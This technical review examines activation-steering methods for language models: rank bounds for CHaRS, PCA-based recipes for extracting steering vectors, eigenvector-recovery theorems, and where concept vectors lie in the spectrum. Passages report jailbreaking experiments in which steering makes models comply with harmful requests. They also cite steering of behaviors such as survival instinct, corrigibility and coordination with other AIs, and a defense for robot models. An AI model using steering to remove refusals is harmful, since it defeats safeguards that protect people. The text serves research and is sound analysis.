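Suppose the source and target sets each have two equal-sized clusters in two dimensions, with source centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and target centroids at (0, 3) and (10, 5). Without the entropy penalty, the optimal plan matches each source centroid with the target centroid above it, which gives the shifts (0, 3) and (0, 5). If the kernel is narrow, an activation near (0, 0) moves by about (0, 3). An activation halfway between the source centroids moves by (0, 4), which is also the difference-in-means.

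### Deriving the bound

The steering covariance describes how the vectors vᵢⱼ spread around their weighted mean. That mean is

v̄ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ(bⱼ − aᵢ) = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = b̄ − ā

The middle step holds because the columns of P add up to the target shares and the rows to the source shares. Averaging cluster means by cluster size gives the mean of the whole set, so ā and b̄ are the ordinary means of the source and target activations, and v̄ is the difference-in-means vector δ. Subtracting it from a single steering vector gives

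vᵢⱼ − v̄ = (bⱼ − b̄) − (aᵢ − ā)

Every centered steering vector is thus a centered target centroid minus a centered source centroid. The K centered source centroids satisfy Σᵢ pᵢ(aᵢ − ā) = 0, so any one of them follows from the others, and at most K − 1 are independent. The same is true of the target centroids. Together they span at most (K − 1) + (K − 1) dimensions, and the covariance

Σᵥ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ(vᵢⱼ − v̄)(vᵢⱼ − v̄)ᵀ

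is zero in every direction orthogonal to that space. Its rank is therefore at most 2K − 2.

With K = 15 and 4,096-dimensional activations, there are 225 steering vectors. If they were unrelated, their covariance could have rank as high as 224. But they all come from 30 centroids, so the rank is at most 28, less than 0.7% of the available dimensions.

The exact rank depends on which weights in the plan are zero. If the plan pairs each source cluster with a different target cluster, only K steering vectors have nonzero weight. After subtracting their mean, these vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions, or 14 for K = 15. This pairing is possible only if the two clusters in each pair have equal shares, which real clusters rarely do.

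If every weight is positive, the covariance includes all K² vectors. Subtracting two that share a source centroid gives vᵢⱼ − vᵢₗ = bⱼ − bₗ, and subtracting two that share a target gives a difference between source centroids. The span of the deviations therefore contains all the differences within each set of centroids, and the rank is exactly 2K − 2 unless the centroids are specially aligned. In the two-dimensional example, the one-to-one plan has deviations of (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the rank is one. Putting a weight of ¼ on every pair adds the vectors (10, 5) and (−10, 3) and raises the rank to two.

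The entropy penalty makes every weight in P positive, although some can be tiny. The CHaRS covariance should therefore reach its maximum rank of 2K − 2. With K = 1 there is only one vector, so the covariance is zero and CHaRS reduces to difference-in-means.

### Is the variance concentrated within those dimensions?

Abdullaev and colleagues plot the cumulative explained variance of the steering covariance for three models, using up to 15 components. In one plot, the curve reaches exactly 100% at 2(K − 1) components, which is their bound. The derivation doesn't depend on the data coming from a language model, so a curve that reached 100% later would indicate a bug. If we drew 30 random points in 4,096 dimensions and split them into two sets of 15, the curve would also reach 100% at 28 components.

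They also find that a few top components hold most of the variance. This doesn't follow from the bound, though they describe it as matching their theory too, because a matrix of rank 28 can have 28 equal nonzero eigenvalues. The concentration is the empirical result, and judging it requires a baseline.

Random centroids are the simplest baseline. If the 30 points had equal variance in all directions and the plan weighted all pairs about equally, each of the 28 components would hold between roughly 3% and 4.2% of the variance. If the measured first component held 30%, for example, it would be far above this baseline.

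This baseline is too easy to beat, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. K-means tends to separate its centroids along those directions, since splitting the data there reduces the squared distances most. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations would therefore also produce a steep curve, even though it has no clusters. If the measured curve is no steeper than that one, the concentration comes from the activation covariance, not from how the model groups examples of a concept. The plots include neither comparison.

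### Truncating the shifts

Abdullaev and colleagues use the concentration to build a truncated version of CHaRS. They compute the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the steering covariance and keep only the first L:

ṽ(h) = v̄ + c₁(h)u₁ + … + c_L(h)u_L

The coefficients c depend on where h lies among the source clusters. The method uses components of the steering covariance, unlike methods that project a steering vector onto the top components of the activations.

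The steering covariance overstates how much the shifts can vary. It treats all K² vectors as separate data points, but v̂(h) depends on h only through the distances to the K source centroids. For each source cluster, the formula first averages over the targets, which gives a single displacement

Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ

and then blends the K displacements. Blends of K vectors vary in at most K − 1 dimensions around their mean. With K = 15, the shifts that tokens receive vary in at most 14 dimensions, although the covariance can have rank 28.

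The top components of Σᵥ may therefore describe variation that is absent from the shifts applied to tokens. In the two-dimensional example, the plan with equal weights sends both source clusters toward the same point, (5, 4). Their displacements, (5, 4) and (−5, 4), differ only because the source centroids differ. The differences between the target centroids still contribute to Σᵥ, but averaging removes them from the shifts. If the target centroids were much farther apart than the source centroids, the first few components could consist almost entirely of this unused variation, and the truncated method would do little more than add δ.

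In jailbreaking experiments, which measure how often steering gets a model to comply with harmful requests, CHaRS generally did somewhat better than a single vector. Abdullaev and colleagues also varied L from 1 to 15 in these experiments, keeping the number of clusters fixed. They tested both added vectors and directional ablation in each of two models and found no clear trend. Some small values of L matched or beat the full method, while others did worse than plain difference-in-means, most noticeably in Qwen2.5-3B with directional ablation. If the top components contained the useful part of the variation, performance should rise over the first few and then level off.

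The results also varied irregularly with the number of clusters. The test set had only 104 prompts, so each prompt changes the success rate by about one percentage point. The team also chose the K that scored best on these same tests, which favors CHaRS over a baseline with nothing to tune.

### Toxicity and the cost in perplexity

The toxicity experiments compare the full and truncated methods on more prompts. Abdullaev and colleagues had three models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that often lead to toxic continuations, and used a classifier to detect toxic output. The baseline is Linear-AcT, an earlier method that shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss on text, so lower is better. It is measured here on sentences from Wikipedia. MMLU is a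 multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Llama3-8B | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (language model as judge) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| CHaRS, truncated | 1.17% | 4.47% | 9.79 | 64.4% |

Both versions of CHaRS leave less toxicity than Linear-AcT. The two versions differ by 0.06 percentage points, which is less than the spread between runs. On the other two models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the truncated version scores slightly higher for toxicity with the classifier and slightly lower with the judge. So truncation doesn't seem to hurt here, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

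Both versions of CHaRS modestly degrade general language ability in Abdullaev and colleagues' results, although the paper concludes that neither does. On Llama3-8B, CHaRS raises Wikipedia perplexity by 7.4% and the truncated version raises it by 6.8%, compared with 1.6% for Linear-AcT. Perplexity also rises more than with Linear-AcT on the other two models, and on Gemma2-2B the truncated version's MMLU score falls from 53.0% to 50.2%. The perplexity of the generated text, scored by a separate model, hardly changes. Part of CHaRS's advantage in reducing toxicity might come from steering more strongly, since the comparison doesn't hold the increase in perplexity fixed.

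The experiments also leave out the comparison that would isolate the clusters, which is CHaRS against plain difference-in-means on toxicity. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran it on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The analysis starts from the identity v̄ = δ. If wᵢ(h) is the weight that an activation h gives to cluster i, then

v̂(h) − δ = Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

CHaRS can differ from difference-in-means only if these weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the released toxicity code, they barely differ. The code clusters averages over whole texts, which lie close together and far from any individual token. For a typical token, the largest kernel weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The code uses K = 4, so the steering covariance has rank at most 6 and the shifts vary in at most 3 dimensions.

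As a result, the shifts that different tokens receive differ from their average by at most about 2% of the average's length, or about 0.04% in squared length. Even if three components explained all the variance among these shifts, they would account for only this 0.04%, and the mean would account for nearly all the rest. Makarov also ran CHaRS at every layer, as the original experiments do, and compared it with adding difference-in-means at every layer. Across two models and two steering strengths, toxicity agreed to within 10% and perplexity to within 2% in all eight tests.

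These tests don't cover jailbreaking or Llama3-8B, where the reported advantage over Linear-AcT was larger. The jailbreaking experiments use activations from the last token of each prompt. When Makarov fitted the default method to last tokens, it did reduce toxicity more than difference-in-means on Granite.

A version designed to treat tokens differently did better. It used 32 clusters of individual tokens, a weak entropy penalty and a narrow kernel. At the highest strength tested, it left 39% less toxicity than difference-in-means on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. But a control built from the same clusters, which gave nearly every token the same shift, also left about 30% less than that baseline on both models. So some of the gain may come from a better single vector, and Makarov leaves open whether several directions are needed.

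The 32-cluster version badly degraded the text at that strength when run with the released code's strong entropy penalty. On Gemma, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 to 0.53. The two-dimensional example suggests why. Its equal-weight plan moves both source clusters toward (5, 4), so at strength 3 they overshoot that point. The cluster at (0, 0) lands at (15, 12), and the one at (10, 0) lands at (−5, 12). They switch sides and end up twice as far apart as before.

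### Sample size and fine-tuning can also limit rank

The 2K − 2 bound comes from replacing the activations in each set with K centroids. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses individual examples instead. It pulls each activation toward the target examples and pushes it away from the source examples, giving nearby examples the most weight. Each shift is a weighted sum of the vectors between the current activation and all the examples, so the bound no longer applies. The shifts can vary in many more dimensions, even though the model is the same.

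The number of examples also limits the rank. A covariance estimated from n vectors has rank at most n − 1, because the vectors' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so at most n − 1 of them are independent. This limit applies to all the covariances in this literature. It has no effect on the spectrum of Pythia-160M, which comes from far more tokens than dimensions, but it matters a great deal for difference covariances, because researchers often have only a few hundred contrasting pairs.

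Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, and the true variance of the differences is the same in every direction. Each true component then holds 0.024% of the variance. The covariance estimated from the pairs has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, so its participation ratio and effective rank can't exceed 99. Its first component holds about 1.3% of the variance, more than 50 times the true share. Finding that 99 dimensions explain all the variance would therefore reflect only the number of pairs. The right baseline here is a set of random vectors with the same number of samples and dimensions.

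Fine-tuning can also limit the rank of the displacement matrix, where the displacements are the activations after fine-tuning minus those before. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to some of its weight matrices. A rank-one update has the form rsᵀ, where r and s are vectors. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* uses a simplified model with linear attention to examine when such an update has the same effect as adding a steering vector.

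In one layer of such a model, attention adds the vector W_O W_V m to the residual stream. Here m = Σₜ cₜhₜ is a weighted sum of the activations in the context, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. The query and key matrices determine the weights cₜ. If fine-tuning changes W_V to W_V + rsᵀ, the output changes by

W_O(rsᵀ)m = (sᵀm) W_O r

The factor sᵀm is a number that depends on the text, but W_O r is the same vector every time. If W_O changes by rsᵀ instead, the output changes by (sᵀW_V m) r, which is a multiple of r. In both cases, the shifts lie along a single direction for any data. A rank-one change to the query or key matrix alters the weights cₜ, so the output changes by W_O W_V Σₜ Δcₜhₜ. The direction of this shift depends on the tokens in the context, so it can differ between inputs.

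In the experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, updates to the value and output matrices produced shifts of exactly rank one, in agreement with the theorem. Updates to the query and key matrices produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all four matrices could change, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and their effects did not simply add to those of the value and output updates.

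*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real language models. In many of the cases studied, LoRA fine-tuning essentially added a constant steering vector. A constant shift is a stronger property than rank one, because the theorem allows the shift's size and even its sign to vary between tokens. The finding is empirical, so it may not hold for other models or tasks.

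### Theorems that assume a dominant direction

Another group of theorems concerns whether principal component analysis can find a direction that already dominates. They start from the spiked covariance model, which *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) writes as

Σ = τββᵀ + I

Here β is a unit vector and I is the identity matrix. The variance is 1 + τ along β and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. This covariance has full rank, and its dominant direction is an assumption about the data. The theorems prove that the first principal component of a sample will be close to β.

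The usual tool is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far eigenvectors can rotate when a matrix changes slightly. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) introduced a version that requires only a gap between the true eigenvalues, without a condition on the estimated ones. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states a form of it for the space spanned by the first k components:

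sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

Σ̂ is the estimated covariance, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest error in any direction, and Θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated spaces. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes the eigenvalue gap as the strength of the signal and the estimation error as noise.

Take the spectrum 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose the estimation error is 2. For the first component, the gap is 86, so the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is at most 4/86, and the angle is at most 2.7 degrees. For the space spanned by the first two components, the gap is only 1 and the bound is 4, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. An accurate estimate of the dominant component therefore doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of the later ones. In many language models the dominant component comes from massive activations, so the best-estimated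 direction may carry almost no information about the text.

Useful guarantees also need large gaps. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) points out that the classical theorem needs a gap about 157 times the noise to guarantee an error of 0.01. The paper proves better bounds for noise that isn't strongly correlated with the matrix's eigenvectors. *The Matching Principle* (2026) proves a recovery result for several dominant directions at once, if the estimation error is at most half the gap. It also uses a third definition of effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the spectrum above, this is 100/90, or about 1.11.

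In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to models that control robots. For each of many concepts, such as "gasoline" or "knife", they generate instructions that mention it, record the activations, and take the first principal component as the concept's direction. When an instruction activates harmful concepts strongly enough, their system weakens those concepts' directions. Their theorem assumes that the matrix for concept i has the form λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ plus bounded noise, where aᵢ is the true concept direction, and that the eigenvalue gap doesn't vanish. Under these assumptions, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is at most a constant times √(log d / n), where n is the number of instructions.

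The theorem depends mostly on its assumption that each concept produces one dominant component. Wen and colleagues call their matrix a covariance, but define it as the average of hhᵀ without subtracting the mean. Every instruction in the "gasoline" set mentions gasoline, so the concept may be about equally strong in all of them. If so, subtracting the mean would remove most of it. Without that step, the first component could lie close to the mean activation, which includes everything else the instructions have in common. In experiments, the system cut the success of attacks by more than 70%, which is evidence that the directions are useful but doesn't show that the assumption holds.

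The sample size is also a concern, because Wen and colleagues use 40 instructions per concept by default. With 4,096 dimensions, √(log d / n) is about 0.46, which the bound multiplies by an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, the bound would allow an angle of up to 27 degrees.

When dimensions far outnumber samples, as *Recovery Limits for Eigenvector Alignment in HDLSS Spiked Covariance Models* (2026) notes, principal component analysis behaves in a qualitatively different way. The same paper credits Paul (2007) with earlier results for the case in which dimensions and samples grow together. In the spiked model above, with γ = d/n, the estimated direction β̂ satisfies approximately

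cos²(β̂, β) = (1 − γ/τ²) / (1 + γ/τ) if τ > √γ, and 0 otherwise

For 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, γ is about 41, so any direction with τ below 6.4 is undetectable. Its estimate is nearly orthogonal to the true direction, even though the true variance along it may be seven times that of any other direction. If τ is 20, the estimate is off by about 57 degrees with 100 pairs and about 8 degrees with 10,000.

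With enough data and a large enough gap, the estimated component converges to the true one. But that component is useful for steering only if the behavior also lies along the direction of greatest variance. In the earlier example where v\* lies along the fifth axis, principal component analysis on the pooled activations would find the first axis almost perfectly, but steering along it would not move any activation closer to its partner.

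## Do steering directions lie among the top principal components?

Steering directions don't have to lie among the top principal components, because a steering vector has to capture the difference between two particular conditions, which may not be what makes activations vary most. Two recent studies found that steering and concept vectors usually have less of their length in the top components than a random vector would. However, both studies cover a narrow set of behaviors, and one takes its components from a matrix that isn't computed from activations.

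### Variance and separation

Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of activations from two classes, such as refusals and compliant answers. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let Σ_W be the covariance within a class, averaged over the two. The class means lie δ/2 on either side of the overall mean, so the activation covariance of the pooled data is

Σ = Σ_W + ¼ δδᵀ

PCA finds δ only if the second term is large enough relative to the first. In the earlier five-dimensional example, Σ_W has eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and δ lies along the fifth axis. The pooled variance along that axis is 1 + ‖δ‖²/4, which exceeds 90 only if δ is longer than about 18.9. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the axis, so the class means would have to be about 19 standard deviations apart. If the classes are Gaussian, a separation of 4 standard deviations is enough to classify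 about 98% of activations correctly, but the axis then holds less than 5% of the total variance.

A concept can be easy to detect and still contribute little variance. Xenos and colleagues drop any direction along which the unwanted examples are more spread out than the target examples, rather than ranking directions by total variance.

### Ways of extracting a direction

Several common methods for computing steering vectors use PCA but apply it to different matrices. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes one that takes the first component of the pooled activations. Another pairs activations at random, ignoring class labels, and applies PCA to their differences after scaling each difference to length one. Before scaling, the difference between two independent activations has twice the pooled covariance, so this method targets nearly the same direction. The scaling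 limits the influence of activations with very large norms.

Other recipes use the differences Δ between matched pairs. Centering these differences removes their mean δ and leaves only their covariance Σ_Δ. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a variant that multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. The signed differences average about zero, so centering them no longer removes δ. The toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, leaving Δ/2 and −Δ/2. This has the same effect as including every difference with both signs.

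The table compares the recipes, including the ideal case in which every difference equals the same vector v\*.

| Recipe | Matrix whose first eigenvector it takes | Result if every difference equals v\* |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | none | v\* exactly |
| PCA of pooled activations | Σ_W + ¼ δδᵀ | close to v\* only if v\* is long compared with the spread |
| PCA of random pairs | about twice the matrix above, before scaling | the same |
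| PCA of matched differences | Σ_Δ | undefined |
| PCA of matched differences with random signs | δδᵀ + Σ_Δ | the direction of v\*, up to sign |
| PCA after subtracting pair midpoints | ¼ (δδᵀ + Σ_Δ) | the direction of v\*, up to sign |

In this ideal case from Im and Li, only ordinary PCA of the matched differences yields no direction. The PCA methods that recover the direction don't determine its sign, because an eigenvector and its negative are equally valid. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by checking which class has the larger average projection onto the vector.

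Even with δ kept in the matrix, PCA can miss the steering direction. Suppose each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, and the desired answer is A in half of the questions and B in the rest. Each difference is then b + ℓ or b − ℓ, where b is the change in behavior and ℓ is the change from answering B to answering A. Let b and ℓ be orthogonal, with lengths 2 and 3. The mean difference is b, because the ℓ terms cancel. The covariance of the differences is ℓℓᵀ, so ordinary PCA returns ℓ. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences changes the matrix to bbᵀ + ℓℓᵀ, which has eigenvalues 4 for b and 9 for ℓ, so ℓ is still the top component.

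Im and Li compared four recipes for steering vectors on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions. They measured the average probability of the target answer after adding each vector at layer 13, and again after subtracting it. The table shows the gap between the two results in percentage points. A good steering vector produces a large gap. The classifier recipe uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two classes apart.

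| Behavior | Difference-in-means | PCA of differences | PCA of pooled activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 22 | 12 | 20 |
| Corrigibility | 61 | 13 | 1 | 42 |
| One-boxing | 33 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal | 64 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Self-awareness | 50 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 49 | 11 | 8 | 23 |

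Difference-in-means has the largest effect on every behavior, and for refusal the PCA vectors do almost nothing. But the vectors differed in length as well as direction. Im and Li gave the PCA vectors a length of one and multiplied them by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Some of the PCA vectors might have worked better with a larger multiplier.

Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility activations doesn't depend on vector length. The positive and negative examples separate clearly along the mean difference and along the classifier's direction, but they vary in a direction nearly orthogonal to the vector extracted by PCA of differences. The answer letters may be part of the reason, since they would affect both PCA recipes. When Im and Li added the vectors, the two recipes gave target probabilities within half a percentage point of each other on every behavior.

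The ranking varies more across behaviors for free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the behavior. Difference-in-means had the largest effect on four of the seven behaviors and the classifier on the other three, so neither PCA method came first on any.

### When the mean difference follows a principal axis

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give conditions under which the mean difference lies exactly along a principal component. Write zⱼ for an activation's coordinate along component j, measured from the mean, and λⱼ for the eigenvalue. They make two assumptions:

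- The probability density of an activation depends only on Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ, so points of equal density form ellipsoids.
- A flat boundary at right angles to one component, u_k, separates the classes. An activation is positive if z_k is above some threshold τ, and negative if it is below.

The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of any other coordinate zⱼ doesn't change the density, which depends only on zⱼ², or the class, which depends only on z_k. Every positive activation with zⱼ = 5 has an equally likely positive counterpart with zⱼ = −5, and their zⱼ values cancel in the class mean. Only the coordinate along u_k remains, so δ points along u_k. This direction also gives the shortest path to the boundary, because a push in a unit direction q must have length |τ − z_k| / |u_kᵀq| to reach it, which is smallest when q is parallel to u_k.

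The argument works for any k, and Bodin and colleagues point out that u_k may have a small eigenvalue. For example, if the activations are Gaussian with variances 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the boundary passes through the mean, each class mean lies 0.80 standard deviations from the overall mean. The difference between the class means has length 15.1 if the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, and 1.6 if it is perpendicular to the fifth. Both differences are perfect steering directions by this criterion, but only the first lies along the top component.

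The second assumption matters a lot. If the boundary is perpendicular to a vector w that isn't a principal axis, the same symmetry argument in rescaled coordinates shows that δ is parallel to Σw. Multiplying by Σ stretches w along the high-variance axes. If two axes have variances 90 and 1 and w = (1, 1), the mean difference points along (90, 1), less than one degree from the first component, although w is 45 degrees from it. So in this model, mean differences lean toward the top components by default. If a mean difference has almost no component along them, then w has almost none either.

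Real activations may not fit the model, which treats them as a single ellipsoidal cloud cut in two, with no gap between the classes. Harmful and harmless prompts may well form separate clusters. Bodin and colleagues' experiments compare sources of example data for steering refusal in two 8-billion-parameter models, so they don't settle this question.

### Concept vectors and the unembedding matrix

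In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) measured where concept vectors lie in 17 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and other families. They used 27 word-level concepts, including verb endings, male and female, country and capital, and English and French. Each concept had 4 to 228 word pairs. They ran each word through the model by itself, recorded the final layer's activations, and averaged the differences between paired words to get the concept vector.

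Acharya and colleagues compute their principal components from the unembedding matrix, not from activations. This matrix converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Each token w has a row γ(w), and its score is the inner product of γ(w) with the activation. They average γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ over the tokens of one language, without subtracting the mean, add a small multiple of the identity matrix, and take the eigenvectors. A large eigenvalue means that a push along that direction changes many token scores, but activations may vary little along it. The averaged matrix is therefore closer to the matrix H inside the sensitivity matrix than to the activation covariance.

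Acharya and colleagues compute the share of a concept vector v's squared length that lies along each eigenvector uᵢ, which is (vᵀuᵢ)²/‖v‖². Starting from the largest eigenvalue, they plot the vector's cumulative share against the cumulative share of the eigenvalues. The curve would follow the diagonal if the vector's squared length were distributed in proportion to the eigenvalues. The "Gini deviation" is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, and it is negative when the vector lies more in the low-eigenvalue directions. It was negative for all 17 models, with an average of −0.282, and they call this anti-concentration.

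A random vector would also produce a negative Gini deviation. If the eigenvalues are 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a vector spread evenly over the five axes has 20% of its squared length on the first axis, which has 90% of the total variance. Its curve therefore runs far below the diagonal, and its Gini deviation is −0.36. Acharya and colleagues report Gini deviations between −0.16 and −0.21 for random vectors in nine Qwen models. The average is −0.18 for random vectors and −0.31 for concept vectors, so about three-fifths of the concept vectors' deviation in these models would be expected by chance.

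A second measure compares concept vectors with random vectors in all 17 models. It is the share of the eigenvalue total held by the top principal components needed to capture half of a vector's squared length. This share averages 0.926 for concept vectors and 0.758 for random ones. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Concept vectors | Random vectors | Gini deviation of concept vectors |
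|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.783 | −0.359 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 | −0.436 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.964 | 0.796 | −0.389 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 | −0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 | −0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 | −0.140 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 | −0.076 |

Concept vectors lie further down the spectrum than random ones in 14 of the 17 models. The two Llama models show essentially no difference, and in OLMoE the concept vectors tend to lie nearer the top.

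The most extreme values may be artifacts of a few outlier coordinates. In Qwen3-8B, half of the concept vector's squared length lies in directions that together have less than 0.1% of the eigenvalue total. Running each word alone places it at or next to the first position, where massive activations often occur. Any difference in the size of these activations between two words would enter the concept vector.

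### Could subtraction cause the effect?

Subtracting one activation from another removes what they share. If the activations for different words share a large component along the top eigenvectors, their differences will be small along those directions, whether or not the concept is represented there.

Subtracting one row of the unembedding matrix from another cancels their shared mean. If that mean were zero, the difference between two randomly chosen rows would follow the spectrum, with a Gini deviation near zero. Acharya and colleagues instead found an average deviation of about −0.10 across four models. Canceling the mean would give this value if the mean row lay along the top eigenvector and accounted for about 20% of the eigenvalue total. For concept pairs, such as "king" minus "queen", the deviation was between +0.05 and +0.10. The token vectors for a concept thus differ mostly along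 high-eigenvalue directions, although the activations do not.

Acharya and colleagues extracted directions with two other methods to check for an artifact of subtraction. In the first, they found the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differs most between the paired words for each concept, and took the directions those features add to the activation. In the second, they trained linear classifiers, often called probes, to recognize each concept and used the classifiers' weights as the directions.

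| Model | Mean difference | Autoencoder features | Probe weights | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.389 | −0.240 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.364 | −0.276 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | −0.193 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | – | −0.167 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | – | −0.185 | −0.175 |

Acharya and colleagues conclude that subtraction doesn't explain the effect, since all the values are negative, but comparison with random vectors makes this less convincing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mean differences score 0.097 below random vectors, while the probe weights score only 0.010 below them. Gemma's eigenvalues are more concentrated than Qwen's, so random vectors should score at least as low there. Relative to that baseline, the autoencoder features would also show a much smaller effect than the mean differences. In the published plots, nearly all the curves from both methods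 still lie below the band for random vectors. A small effect probably remains, but subtraction could account for much of the larger effect in the mean differences.

Probes also aren't a neutral check, because they can find a different direction from the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a probe tends toward the direction with the widest margin between the classes as the penalty on its weights approaches zero. The Gemma-2-9B probes failed, with 50% accuracy on 25 of the 27 concepts, so Acharya and colleagues left them out.

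### Splitting a vector and injecting the parts

Acharya and colleagues then tested whether steering has different effects at the two ends of the unembedding spectrum. They projected each concept vector onto the top 10% of the unembedding eigenvectors and, separately, onto the bottom 10%. They added each projection at four layers between 50% and 87% of the model's depth and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. The last column is Cohen's d, the average difference in perplexity between the two projections divided by its standard deviation across concepts or a similar measure of spread. It is positive when the top projection raises perplexity more.

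| Model | Strength | Perplexity increase, top 10% | Perplexity increase, bottom 10% | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 82% | 197,000% | −0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% | −0.32 |

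On Gemma and the two Llama models, the top part disrupts the text more than the bottom part. The two parts don't differ significantly on Mistral, or on Qwen2.5-3B at the lower strength. At the higher strength, the bottom part disrupts Qwen's text far more than the top part.

The Gemma results and the low-strength result on Llama-3.2-3B are the most informative, because the models still work in those cases. A 383% increase means perplexity is almost five times its normal value, and comparing two models this badly broken is of little use for judging practical steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the strength to 10 also reverses the order of the averages, with perplexity rising by 230% for the top part and 90,000% for the bottom part. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results.

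These effect sizes measure damage to ordinary text, not control over the concept, so a push that did nothing would score best. Showing that the low-eigenvalue part is better for steering would require comparing how far each part shifts the concept when both raise perplexity by the same amount.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that pushing along the top directions disrupts sentences because those directions contain grammatical information. They trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from each end of the spectrum. The classifiers were more accurate with the top 10% of directions in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and slightly less accurate in both Qwen 2.5 models. This fits the injection results for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but not for Mistral, where the top directions contain slightly more grammatical information but pushing along them does no more damage. The differences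 are also small. Either end alone gives an accuracy of 51 to 64%, compared with 78 to 86% for the full activation, so grammatical information is spread across the whole spectrum.

### Learned vectors and the activation covariance

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, compared steering vectors with components of the activation covariance. They trained the vectors instead of computing them from contrasting examples. First, they trained a "teacher" copy of a model by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Then they froze the original model and trained one constant vector for each of several layers, so that adding the vectors would make the model's output match the teacher's. On most tasks, these vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's improvement.

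For each layer, Cai and colleagues took the top 10% of the principal components of the original model's activations. The learned vectors had only about 1 to 2% of their squared length in this subspace. The isotropic baseline is 10%, and random vectors in a model with 1,536 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points around it, so a share of 1 to 2% is at least seven standard deviations below this baseline. The result held for four scientific subjects and for up to nine vectors that they trained one after another, each orthogonal to the earlier ones.

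They also tested whether a vector in the top components could work equally well. During training, they repeatedly removed the part of each vector outside the top 30% of components. The share of squared length in the top 10% rose to about 15%, but accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and the restricted vectors did not recover the teacher's gain. A vector spread evenly over the top 30% would have a third of its squared length in the top 10%. The trained vectors had less than half of that, so even inside the restricted space they were weighted toward the lower-variance directions.

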